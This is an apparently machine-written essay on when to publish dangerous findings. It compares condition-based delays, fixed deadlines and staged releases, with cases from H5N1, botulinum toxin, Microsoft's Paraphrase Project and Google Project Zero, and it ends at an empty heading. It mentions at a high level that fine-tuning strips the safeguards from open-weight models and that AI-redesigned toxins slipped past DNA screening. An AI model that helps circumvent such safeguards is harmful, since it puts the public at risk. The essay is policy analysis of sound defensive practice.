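# When to publish dangerous research: disclosure timing in biosecurity, computer security and AI

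## What disclosure timing is and when a harm has no patch

Disclosure timing is the choice of when to make the details of a finding public, and what event should trigger their release. Most researchers publish once the work is finished and a journal accepts it, without thinking about timing. The choice becomes hard when the finding could also help someone do damage, as with a change that makes a virus spread more easily, a flaw in a program that millions of people run, or an AI model that can generate thousands of fake news stories. Biologists, computer security researchers and AI developers have developed conflicting practices for such cases.

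Attackers and defenders read the same papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) weigh how much a publication helps each side. It may give attackers something they lacked, but it may also warn defenders or help them build a protection, so the security value of publishing depends on which effect is larger. The balance varies widely. When a flaw in a web browser becomes public, a thief can use the description to break in, and the browser's maker can use it to fix the flaw. But a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter against a nuclear attack. Shevlane and Dafoe count only deliberate misuse and the defences against it, not the ordinary benefits of open science, which a delay also postpones. A finding can therefore do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

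Publication also cannot be undone. A journal can retract a paper, but it cannot delete the copies people have already saved. Even a private disclosure is hard to contain. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, cites one expert's warning that once a government has a finding, even on a "need-to-know" basis, its further spread is very difficult to control. Researchers who have waited too long can still publish, but they can do almost nothing to reverse the effects of publishing too early. This alone does not justify waiting, because people can also come to harm in the meantime, for instance when burglars already know about a faulty lock and its owners do not.

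### Four choices inside one decision

Deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding involves four choices: which parts to reveal, to whom, when, and what event should trigger disclosure.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, separated several of these in a framework it proposed in 2007. In NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools taken from that framework, researchers choose separately among options for content, timing and distribution. The board designed the tools for dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The term is still common in the literature, but federal rules no longer use it. In July the United States Government (2026) replaced its policies on the subject with one on "dangerous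 gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have grave consequences for society. The new policy mostly governs what federal money may pay for, and it sets no rule for when researchers may publish finished results.

A discloser can choose which parts of a finding to release. The least revealing option is to announce that the finding exists without explaining how to reproduce it. The discloser can also release the method, the computer code, the data and, for an AI result, the model's weights. Each part helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a strong scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups who had nearly reached it themselves. Code is more useful to less skilled people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who could not have paid to train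 the model.

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Training adjusts those numbers, over an enormous quantity of examples, until the model's output is good. For the largest models, this takes a great deal of expensive computing. The resulting numbers are called weights, which CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights file and computers big enough to run it has the model.

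In an open-weight release, the developer puts that file where the public can download it. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a short further round of training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, CFG found thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safety guardrail deliberately removed. The main alternative is structured access, in which people use a model through a service the developer controls and never receive the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) places structured access at the hosted end of a spectrum of release, where the developer mediates every use. The developer can then refuse a request or close an account.

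Between secrecy and publication there are many degrees of partial disclosure, which differ in who is told. A finding is under embargo while only its discoverers and those they have told know about it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident, because any one of them can go public.

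Different parts of one finding can be released on different dates and to different audiences. A team at the University of Washington did this with Grover, a model they built to generate fake news so that others could study the threat. They published their paper with the code for building the model and the dataset. For some months, researchers had to email the team for the larger model's weights, which the team then released to everyone. Disclosure may also begin earlier than researchers realize. NSABB notes that scientists describe their work in grant applications, departmental seminars and conference posters, and while training laboratory staff, well before a manuscript exists. A biologist who first considers timing on the day of submission may already have shared the result with many people.

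A plan to publish "later" is incomplete unless it specifies the trigger that will end the wait. Three kinds of event can serve as the trigger.

### A condition, a date or an observation

In a condition-based delay, the discloser withholds details until a stated condition is met, usually that a countermeasure exists. For example, the scientists who reported an apparently new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence until there was an antitoxin. NSABB allows such a delay but asks for a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", without which it is hard to tell a delay from a refusal to publish.

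A fixed deadline is a publication date that the discloser sets when reporting the finding and keeps whether or not a fix is ready. For example, a security researcher may give a software company 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues describe this period as the industry norm in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026).

Such deadlines are part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before telling the public. Older texts call it "responsible disclosure", and *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats the two names as equivalent. Coordination does not require a fixed deadline. CISA and its partners also accept a minimum period, a maximum period or a starting point for negotiation, and they encourage the two sides to adjust the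 embargo if a fix needs more time.

In a staged release, the developer makes a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and observes what happens between steps. For example, OpenAI released successively larger versions of its text-writing model GPT-2 during 2019 while watching for misuse.

| Trigger | Who must act during the wait | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A condition holds (condition-based delay) | Whoever can make the countermeasure, such as a vaccine developer or a public health laboratory | The countermeasure exists, or the parties agree that some other stated condition holds |
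| A date arrives (fixed deadline) | The product's maker, who writes the fix, and the users who must install it | The calendar |
| An observation comes in (staged release) | The developer and outside researchers, who look for misuse and study the model | The developer judges that the evidence so far permits the next step |

Each of the three triggers can fail. A condition may never be met, a date may arrive before anything is ready, and an observer who reports no misuse may have looked in the wrong place. People also combine triggers, for instance by setting a date and extending it if a fix is nearly finished.

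Whichever trigger the discloser picks, rediscovery may happen first, meaning that another person independently finds or rebuilds the same result. CISA and its partners doubt that a long embargo necessarily reduces risk because malicious actors may find the flaw themselves while everyone who knows of it keeps quiet.

### Three grades of repair

Delaying disclosure is meant to give people time to act, and what they can do depends on the harm. A countermeasure is anything that prevents or reduces the harm, such as a vaccine, an antitoxin, a screening tool or a patch. A patch is a change that removes a weakness and that someone can send to everyone affected. An antitoxin is a countermeasure but not a patch, because it treats people who have been poisoned but leaves the toxin as easy to make as before. Software makers also use countermeasures that aren't patches. They sometimes advise customers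 to change a setting, which blunts an attack but leaves the flaw in the program.

The three everyday cases below, all from Shevlane and Dafoe, differ in who has to act before the harm goes away.

**One party can fix it for everyone.** Suppose a shop's website has a flaw that exposes its customers' addresses. The shop corrects the code on its own server, and the next visitor gets the corrected site without doing anything. Programs that people download come close to this, because many update themselves over the internet, but each copy still has to be updated. Landolt and colleagues describe a defender who must discover the flaw, build a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to discover the flaw, turn it into a weapon and strike. CERT/CC treats disclosure as a process that ends when patches or other mitigations are deployed, and it calls whoever must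 take that last step the deployer.

**Many parties must each change or migrate.** Large buildings often have a master key that opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary one. He wrote that no simple and completely effective remedy existed short of giving up the master-key system. Nobody could distribute that remedy to everyone, so each landlord, hotel and office manager had to hear of the problem, decide that fixing it was worth the money and replace the locks. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible, and each side understandably thought its own custom on disclosure was the obvious one. An owner who replaces the locks is permanently rid of the problem, but until then is no better off than if no repair existed.

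**Nobody can fix the weakness, and people can only adapt.** Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. There is no product to correct, and nobody would want to abolish such a sensible habit. A detector for artificial voices might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that running one on ordinary calls would be practical, since it could mean surveillance, heavy computation and false alarms about real people.

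A harm is unpatchable if no single party can remove it by changing a product, so that only slow adaptation or control of access reduces it. The faked voice is a clear example. Whether a harm is unpatchable does not depend on its size. A flaw in a big social network's website could expose hundreds of millions of people and be fixed the same day, while a telephone fraud may cost one firm a moderate sum and still be possible decades later.

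How a developer releases an AI model can also affect which fixes are possible. If a hosted model will explain how to carry out an attack, the developer can alter the model or block the request, and the change reaches every user at once. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version, but those who want to misuse the old one have no reason to install it, unlike users of ordinary software, who install patches to protect themselves.

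When a harm has no patch, a delay can still give people time to prepare defences. The adaptation period is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In the case of imitated voices, a bank could use this period to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and a finance department could get its staff used to ringing back on a known number before they move money.

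## Holding back details until a countermeasure exists

The case for condition-based delay starts from the fact that nobody can undo a publication. Suppose a laboratory learns how to make a virus more dangerous when no vaccine works against it. If the laboratory publishes at once, anyone with enough skill can use the method against people who have no protection. If it waits for a vaccine, the paper is much less useful to an attacker, and other scientists can still read it. A fixed deadline would release the details even if the vaccine was still a year away.

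Biologists have more reason than most researchers to withhold dangerous findings until a countermeasure exists. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks and send out the fix over the internet, whereas a new vaccine or antitoxin usually takes years and has to be physically distributed. Publishing too early could therefore leave people exposed for a long time. But this argument for waiting holds only if someone can make the countermeasure and the delay doesn't hinder their work.

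### What NSABB advised

NSABB wrote in its 2007 tools that any restriction on scientific communication should be "the rare exception rather than the rule". Researchers using the tools first ask what someone could do with the information, how soon, with how much skill, and whether countermeasures exist. If they find no risk, they can stop. Otherwise they ask how large the benefits of communicating would be and how soon those would arrive, and weigh the benefits against the risks.

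They choose among the options only after that. They can publish the work as it stands, add an explanation of why it matters and what precautions they took, or separate the useful science from the technical details that cause concern. They can publish immediately or defer until an agreed endpoint. They can let anyone read the work, restrict it to people who need to know, or keep it from the public altogether. NSABB's example of an endpoint is any change after which communication "no longer poses the same degree of risk", so a countermeasure is not the only endpoint it would accept.

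The board thought that limits on readership made little sense for most scientific journals. It saw more use for them early in a project, when specialists in public health or homeland security might need to start on countermeasures before the finding spread. This is the most defensible way to hold back details, because the people who can make a vaccine get them first.

In November 2012 NSABB (2012) applied the same thinking to a single virus, the H5N1 strain of bird flu, in a draft report for discussion. It listed four attributes that might justify something other than ordinary publication:

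- The research has produced a strain that could do substantial harm to populations of mammals or other animals.
- The harm could come in the near term.
- Countermeasures are unavailable, or too weak, scarce or vulnerable to rely on.
- Misuse would take little further information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

The right decision depends on the date because the available countermeasures change. The board wrote that delay may be appropriate, and that a change in countermeasures could alter how much researchers should communicate. A paper that is too dangerous to publish this year may be acceptable to publish unchanged in three years if countermeasures have improved.

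The draft also tells reviewers to ask, before they consider the benefits, whether this is one of the very rare cases in which no benefit could outweigh the risk. To qualify, the information must enable people with little expertise and ordinary materials to severely harm large populations in the near future, when countermeasures are absent or inadequate. The draft advises against communicating such information at all. The lack of a countermeasure can therefore support either delaying publication or never publishing, depending on how bad the harm would be and how easily someone could cause it.

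### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

H5N1 has killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not pass easily between people. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, gives these figures and traces the dispute over two papers on the virus.

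Two teams with US government funding had each produced a version of H5N1 that spread between laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*.

NSABB reviewed both manuscripts in October 2011 and concluded that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to quickly set up a secure way to give those details to scientists who needed them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the board, passed this advice to the authors and editors, and both journals voluntarily held the papers back.

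In January 2012 many prominent influenza researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, agreed to a short pause in this kind of research. In February a group of influenza and public health experts convened by WHO recommended publishing both papers in full. By April NSABB had reversed its position, unanimously supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voting 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The research pause was still in force in July.

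The board said it had changed its mind because of new information in the revised manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological information and a classified security briefing. The majority now thought the data posed no immediate threat and might help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. Nobody on the board cited a new vaccine or drug. Kawaoka's team had reported that existing vaccines and antivirals worked against its strain, which counts in favour of that paper under the board's later criteria. But in November, five months after Fouchier's paper appeared, the board still called the countermeasures against H5N1 inadequate for a widespread emergency.

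So the papers came out although the countermeasures were, by the board's own account, not good enough. Nobody had made a countermeasure the condition for publication, so this outcome can't fairly be blamed on condition-based delay. The 2011 advice, as Gottron and Shea describe it, was to remove details and share them privately, and it didn't specify when the details could be published. Once private sharing ran into trouble, the choice was between publishing the papers and suppressing their most useful parts indefinitely.

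The WHO group had foreseen some of that trouble. Under an international agreement, countries provide influenza viruses in return for a share in the benefits of the research. A country that could not read the results might stop sending viruses. Vaccine makers need these viruses, so withholding the details could have slowed the development of countermeasures that would have made publication safer.

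Some experts also argued that publication would itself help, because health authorities that knew which changes to look for in wild viruses might get advance warning of a pandemic. Others replied that existing surveillance was too limited for this, and that people watching for a short list of changes might miss others that were just as dangerous. Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member who had voted against Fouchier's paper, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the work, that the review was flawed and had led to bad decisions.

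### Botulinum "type H", 2013

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. Botulinum toxins cause paralysis, and doctors treat patients with antitoxins. The scientists believed that existing antitoxins would not protect people against the new toxin, so they left its gene sequence out of their papers, intending to withhold it until an effective antitoxin existed.

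The arrangement seemed sensible. Doctors learned that an unfamiliar toxin might turn up in a patient, other researchers learned that the field had missed something, and the detail most useful to an attacker stayed private. The condition for releasing that detail was also much easier to state than "when the risk is lower".

The researchers consulted federal agencies before they published, but people later disputed whether the government had advised them to withhold the sequence. Scientists in government laboratories also complained that they waited years to get the strain. The case for withholding details until a countermeasure exists supports keeping a sequence out of a journal, but not keeping samples from the laboratories that test antitoxins.

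In 2015 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an antitoxin doctors already had could neutralise the toxin, which made it less dangerous than the 2013 papers had suggested. The California scientists had been waiting for a countermeasure that already existed. Outside laboratories might have discovered this much sooner if they had received the strain in 2013. The original caution was not foolish, since the scientists had to act on the tests they had. But the mistake suggests that someone other than the discoverer should check the claim that no countermeasure works before anyone uses it to justify a long delay.

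### Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, 2023–25

The best example of the rule working comes from the screening of DNA orders. A scientist who wants to study a protein can order DNA that encodes it from a company. Before making the DNA, the company uses software to check the sequence for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can weaken this check. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that these tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure, much as a writer paraphrases a sentence.

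In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, used openly available tools to redesign the poison ricin on a computer. They asked two large DNA suppliers to screen the results, and thousands of the redesigned sequences passed. Horvitz took the study to a workshop that October, where, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute the paper.

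In a podcast from Microsoft Research, four of the project's authors describe what they did next. Their account, together with the dates that Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, gives for the written reports, produces this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann date their first technical report on the weakness |
| One or two weeks after the discovery | The major screening platforms have a first fix, by Wittmann's account |
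| About July 2024 | After wider tests and better fixes, the team tells an international consortium of DNA suppliers about the weakness and the patches |
| December 2024 | The team releases a preprint, leaving out much of the detail |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper with more detail, and researchers can apply for the most sensitive data |

The first fix dealt with ricin. To see whether it worked more generally, the team redesigned 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and had the makers of the screening software use them to test and improve their tools. This work was done discreetly over ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

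*'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants before the patches, and that in some tests the software caught none of the redesigned ricin. After the patches, the average across tools was 72 per cent. These figures seem to cover all the variants, including many that probably would not work as toxins. For the variants most likely to keep their function, the December 2024 preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports an average of 97 per cent after patching. This figure is not comparable with the 23 per cent, because the two cover different sets of variants. Some tools also did much better than others before the patches.

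Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that the proteins were never made, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The 97 per cent therefore refers to designs that looked dangerous on a computer.

The team had advantages that the influenza researchers lacked. Only a few groups made the screening software, Horvitz could find them, and some of their scientists joined the project. The makers could also fix the software with a patch and send it to the companies that used it. And a toxin redesigned on a computer harms nobody until someone manufactures it, so a check at the point of manufacture can block a great many designs.

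Jake Beal, who worked on one of the screening tools at RTX BBN Technologies, asked the rest of the team whom they could safely tell. They reasoned that they could tell anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because doing so would give away very little and that person might be able to help. Horvitz also consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed the procedures that computer security teams use when they learn of a previously unknown flaw.

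### Fifteen months after the patches

The suppliers had the patches by about July 2024, but the paper did not appear in *Science* until October 2025. If the authors had been waiting only for a countermeasure, they could have published everything more than a year earlier. They spent the time deciding what to put in the paper, which Wittmann says took between a year and a half and nearly two years, compared with a week or two for the first fix.

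Horvitz and his coauthors got contradictory advice from the experts they consulted. Some said that nobody should ever share such information because the consequences could be catastrophic, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. When the authors submitted the paper with some details withheld, the reviewers asked for those details. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work. This did not surprise Horvitz, since the authors were trying to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

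The authors settled on permanent control of access for the most sensitive material. They asked how much each item would help a would-be attacker who could already get the public tools, and they sorted the items into three tiers:

1. The redesigned sequences themselves.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught.
3. The computer code for the whole process.

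A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), handles the requests. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should not find it hard to get access. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down, and they can reply. The system is a smaller, privately run version of the secure channel that NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011.

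The tiers stay restricted even if another countermeasure arrives, and Horvitz describes the review of requests as continuing in perpetuity. The Paraphrase Project therefore held back the finding until there was a patch but restricted the data indefinitely, which makes sense if the data would still help attackers after the patch.

### Who certifies the countermeasure

Someone has to decide when a countermeasure exists, and in biology nobody clearly has that job. NSABB wanted research institutions to keep most decisions about communication, guided by internationally discussed principles. It had already conceded in 2007 that any evaluation of dual-use potential is subjective. The university that employs the discoverer may understand the work better than anyone, but it also has an interest in seeing it published.

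A government's advice may not determine whether a paper is published. Gottron and Shea point out that HHS had no authority over the journals that wanted to publish the H5N1 papers, and that it had earlier failed to dissuade a publisher from printing another paper that raised security concerns. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits. Its editors then said that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers. Conditions on publication therefore bind only the people who accept them, and a researcher who dislikes one journal's terms can try a journal in another country.

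Secret evidence makes certification harder to trust. NSABB changed its advice on H5N1 partly because of a classified briefing, so outsiders could not judge whether the change was sound. The Paraphrase team did publish a measurable result. Microsoft generated the difficult examples, the software makers tried to catch them, and the paper reports the average score. But the people who attacked the software and the people who repaired it wrote the paper together. An independent laboratory with access to the restricted data could provide a better test.

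Even a well-defined countermeasure can exist without offering enough protection. A vaccine may work in a laboratory years before factories can make enough of it, and a government may hold a stockpile that would run out in a week. NSABB's wording covers efficacy, availability and sustainability, but each needs a threshold. The Paraphrase team had to decide that missing about 3 per cent of the most worrying designs was acceptable. Ticong reports that some DNA suppliers do not screen orders at all, so a customer can avoid the improved screening software by ordering from one of them.

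### Countermeasures that never arrive, or stop working

If the parties set too demanding a condition for publication, the wait may never end. Suppose they had agreed to withhold the H5N1 papers until the world could respond adequately to a widespread outbreak. That depends on vaccine factories, hospital capacity and distribution, none of which influenza researchers control. The papers could have stayed unpublished for many years while the virus went on changing in birds.

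One remedy is to agree beforehand on what to do if no countermeasure exists by a certain date. The parties could review the evidence again, accept a weaker condition or admit that they intend to withhold the details for good, as chemists did with toxic molecules that a drug-discovery AI had proposed. Unlike a fixed deadline, such a review date does not oblige anyone to publish, but it stops a temporary restriction from becoming permanent just because everyone has moved on to other work.

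A countermeasure can also stop working after the details are public. In July 2026 the Paraphrase team published another test of the patched software, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). The software largely held up on a harder task, although two of the four screening tools needed upgrades. The team also cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and evade the patched screening. But they warn that the present method will fail if future tools can design working proteins that bear very little resemblance to natural ones. Replacement methods, which would try to predict what a protein does, are not ready for use.

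Holding back details until a countermeasure exists works less well if the countermeasure later deteriorates. NSABB recognised that a change in countermeasures can change the judgement about publication. An author can publish when countermeasures improve, but can't take the paper back if they later get worse, because it is already in thousands of libraries and on thousands of computers. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who also co-wrote the Paraphrase paper, would like to see the exercise repeated every six months. That seems right, because it would treat the countermeasure as something people have to maintain after publication, and the restricted data would still have a use.

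### Whether secrecy slows the countermeasure

How much secrecy hinders work on a countermeasure depends mostly on how many people have to help. The Paraphrase team could produce its fix in private because a small group knew how the software worked, so secrecy probably hindered that stage very little. Developing an antitoxin or a vaccine may require samples from hospitals, animal studies in several laboratories and money from a government that wants to see the evidence. If the discoverer won't share the strain, or if each transfer requires a long negotiation, the people who could develop the countermeasure cannot begin.

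Withholding a finding is also a problem when nobody has thought of the best countermeasure yet. The discoverer can brief the known specialists, but the useful idea may come from someone in a neighbouring field who would never hear about the problem. Before the bird flu experiments, scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread easily among people. Gottron and Shea note that an answer could change how much governments spend on countermeasures. Withholding the result altogether would have removed a reason to prepare. NSABB tried to avoid this in its original advice, which was to publish the conclusion and withhold only the methods.

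Officials and companies may also want to see data before they act. Alexanian says that people who had committed to responsible protein design found the Paraphrase paper much more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained concrete results. Redacting too much can leave readers unable to judge an alarming claim.

Condition-based delay is therefore strongest when only a few known people can make the countermeasure and the discoverer immediately gives them everything they need. It is weaker when more people have to be involved, and weaker still when nobody can say who they should be.

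### When no countermeasure is in prospect

Waiting for a countermeasure would make no sense for mirror bacteria. The molecules of living things have a characteristic handedness, like a left or right glove, and a mirror organism would be built from the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror life, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants. They did not expect adequate countermeasures, and they recommended that nobody create such bacteria and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

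Scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria openly, with a long technical report, when they thought the ability to make the bacteria was at least a decade away. No laboratory had made one yet, so there was no recipe to hold back until a treatment existed. Scientists could still argue about whether anyone should do the work, which is much better than arguing about a completed manuscript.

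The US government has since adopted a similar approach. Its policy of 20 July 2026 ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the policy eight days later as the first explicit government-wide prohibition of its kind. The outcomes that can bring work under the ban include the creation of mirror organisms. If a project might produce a listed outcome but would not clearly do so, an independent body reviews it before an agency decides whether to fund it. Funding recipients that break the rules can lose their current grants and their eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

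The government still allows work on medical countermeasures, but it does not exempt a dangerous experiment just because it might contribute to one. Officials have to weigh that benefit against the possible harm to society. The government uses the funding ban to try to prevent the experiment altogether, whereas a condition-based delay lets a laboratory do the experiment now and publish once a vaccine exists.

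The policy covers finished results in much less detail. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work. Authors are expected to describe their precautions if a journal asks, and research institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

Control through funding also leaves gaps. The ban covers federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would take further legislation. The ban also does not generally prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. The first Paraphrase study was purely computational and used openly available tools.

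## Publishing on a fixed date whether or not a fix exists

Computer security researchers also used to wait for a countermeasure before publishing, and some stopped because the wait was so long. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let each vendor, the company that makes a product, decide when they could publish a flaw in it. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors left some flaws unfixed. This history comes from an FAQ by Project Zero (2019, last updated July 2025), a Google team that has looked for undiscovered flaws in widely used software since 2014.

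Researchers were already arguing in 2000 about when to publish flaws. Some well-known bug hunters gave a company only a few hours' notice before publishing, according to a news report carried that October by the mailing list Information Security News. Many others worked quietly with the company and announced the flaw once a patch was ready. People who favoured full disclosure, meaning prompt publication of all the details, thought secrecy did little to stop criminals. The security specialist Schneier wrote in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that "attackers don't abide by secrecy agreements".

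CERT/CC had not published flaws that had no fix. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still withhold exploits, the programs that show how to attack through a flaw.

CERT/CC's 45-day rule still stands. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. The policy also rejects keeping flaws secret, because people who find flaws and see no responsible disclosure often feel they have to publish them to force the vendor to act.

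### The case for setting a date

A slow fix does harm only if someone besides the vendor and the researcher knows about the flaw, and attackers look for flaws too. Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, says the team regularly finds that an attacker had already discovered and used a flaw it reported. In such cases the embargo keeps the flaw secret from the people it endangers. "Regularly" is vague, and the team can count only the cases that come to light, but a researcher who reports a flaw usually cannot tell whether an attacker has already used it.

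Vendors also have a reason to postpone fixes. The vendor pays for the repair now, while its customers bear most of the harm from an attack that may never come. If the vendor controls the publication date, it can put off the work without anyone outside noticing. With a deadline, it knows when its customers will find out about the flaw. Willis reports that some fixes took more than six months when Project Zero started, and that by 2019 vendors fixed 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported before the deadline. Other things also changed in those years, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement.

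A date also needs much less negotiation than a condition. The Paraphrase team had to decide how good the screening software must be before they could publish, and NSABB had to judge whether countermeasures against bird flu were adequate. A fixed deadline requires no such judgement. Willis wants Project Zero's rule to be simple, consistent and fair, with no favours for any vendor, including Google. Consistency makes the threat to publish believable, since a vendor that expects to negotiate an extension has less reason to hurry.

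The argument that a deadline pressures vendors into repairing a flaw holds only if somebody is able to repair it.

### Project Zero's deadline from 2014 to 2021

At first, Project Zero published each flaw 90 days after reporting it, or sooner if the vendor released a fix. Google (2015) called this deadline a middle-of-the-road choice, between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days that another group of researchers allowed.

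Google made the first major revision to its disclosure policy in February 2015, after a dispute with Microsoft. Microsoft had said when it would release a patch, and Google refused to hold back the details for the two extra days, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. The revision added a 14-day grace period, available only if the vendor told Google before the deadline that it had scheduled a patch for a specific day within those two weeks. Google also moved any deadline that fell on a weekend or an American public holiday to the next working day.

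In January 2020 Project Zero stopped publishing early when a fix arrived. Under the old rule, a vendor that worked quickly also brought forward the publication of the details, often before many customers had installed the patch. Under "Full 90", the details came out on day 90 in either case, so a vendor that finished on day 20 had 70 days to get the patch to its users. Willis had two other reasons for the change:

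- Some vendors had been "papering over the cracks" with hurried patches, which let attackers revive an exploit by changing it slightly.
- Vendors found it hard to predict when a Project Zero researcher would count a flaw as fixed.

Willis hoped the promise of extra time would encourage vendors to fix flaws sooner, but Willis (2021) reports no significant shift in how long they took. Vendors also still worried about details coming out before most users had the patch, so Project Zero gave them an explicit rollout period. Under "90+30", a vendor had 90 days to produce a patch, and if it did, the team waited until 30 days after the patch to publish the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, which the team would publish on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline, the team published the details at once.

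Willis called the new rule a slight regression. Network defenders would have to wait longer for the technical details, which they use to judge how urgent a patch is, test whether it works and write tools that detect attacks. He expected to shorten the periods gradually, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team was still following 90+30 in November 2026.

### "Full X"

Project Zero changed its rule again on 13 November 2026. Under the new version, which Silvanovich (2026) calls "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*, the team publishes X days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed, and no longer allows a grace period. X is 90 for now, and falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

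AI is the reason for the hurry. Silvanovich writes that language models help attackers find flaws and turn them into attacks faster, and make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. With that many reports, it can no longer negotiate each grace period or discuss whether each flaw is really fixed. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date.

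The 30-day rollout period was dropped because a patch reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare a program before and after an update, see what the vendor changed and work out what was wrong. This used to take skilled people some time. Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch comes out. Withholding the details after that hides little from them, and it may persuade users that they can safely install the update next month. She wants vendors to deliver patches faster or protect users in the meantime, for example by switching off the vulnerable part of a program.

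This reasoning seems at odds with the rule. If a vendor releases a patch on day 7, the details would have come out on day 37 under 90+30, but under Full 60 they stay private until day 60, even though Silvanovich assumes that attackers already have them. Unless the vendor asks Project Zero to publish sooner, other defenders wait an extra 23 days. Project Zero seems to have accepted this delay in return for a rule that a computer can apply.

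The team also ignores severity, the usual rating of how much damage a flaw could do. Silvanovich argues that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to discover a flaw. She is right, but users also care how much damage attackers can do once they find it, and a vendor with too few engineers should fix the worst flaws first. Her argument works for Project Zero mainly because the team only reports flaws with a substantial effect on security. It would be weaker for a researcher who also reports hundreds of minor ones.

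Full X starts with the same formula as the 2020 trial, which did not make vendors noticeably faster. The shrinking deadline is new, and nobody yet knows how many vendors can meet a 30-day limit.

### Anthropic sets a shorter deadline and OpenAI sets none

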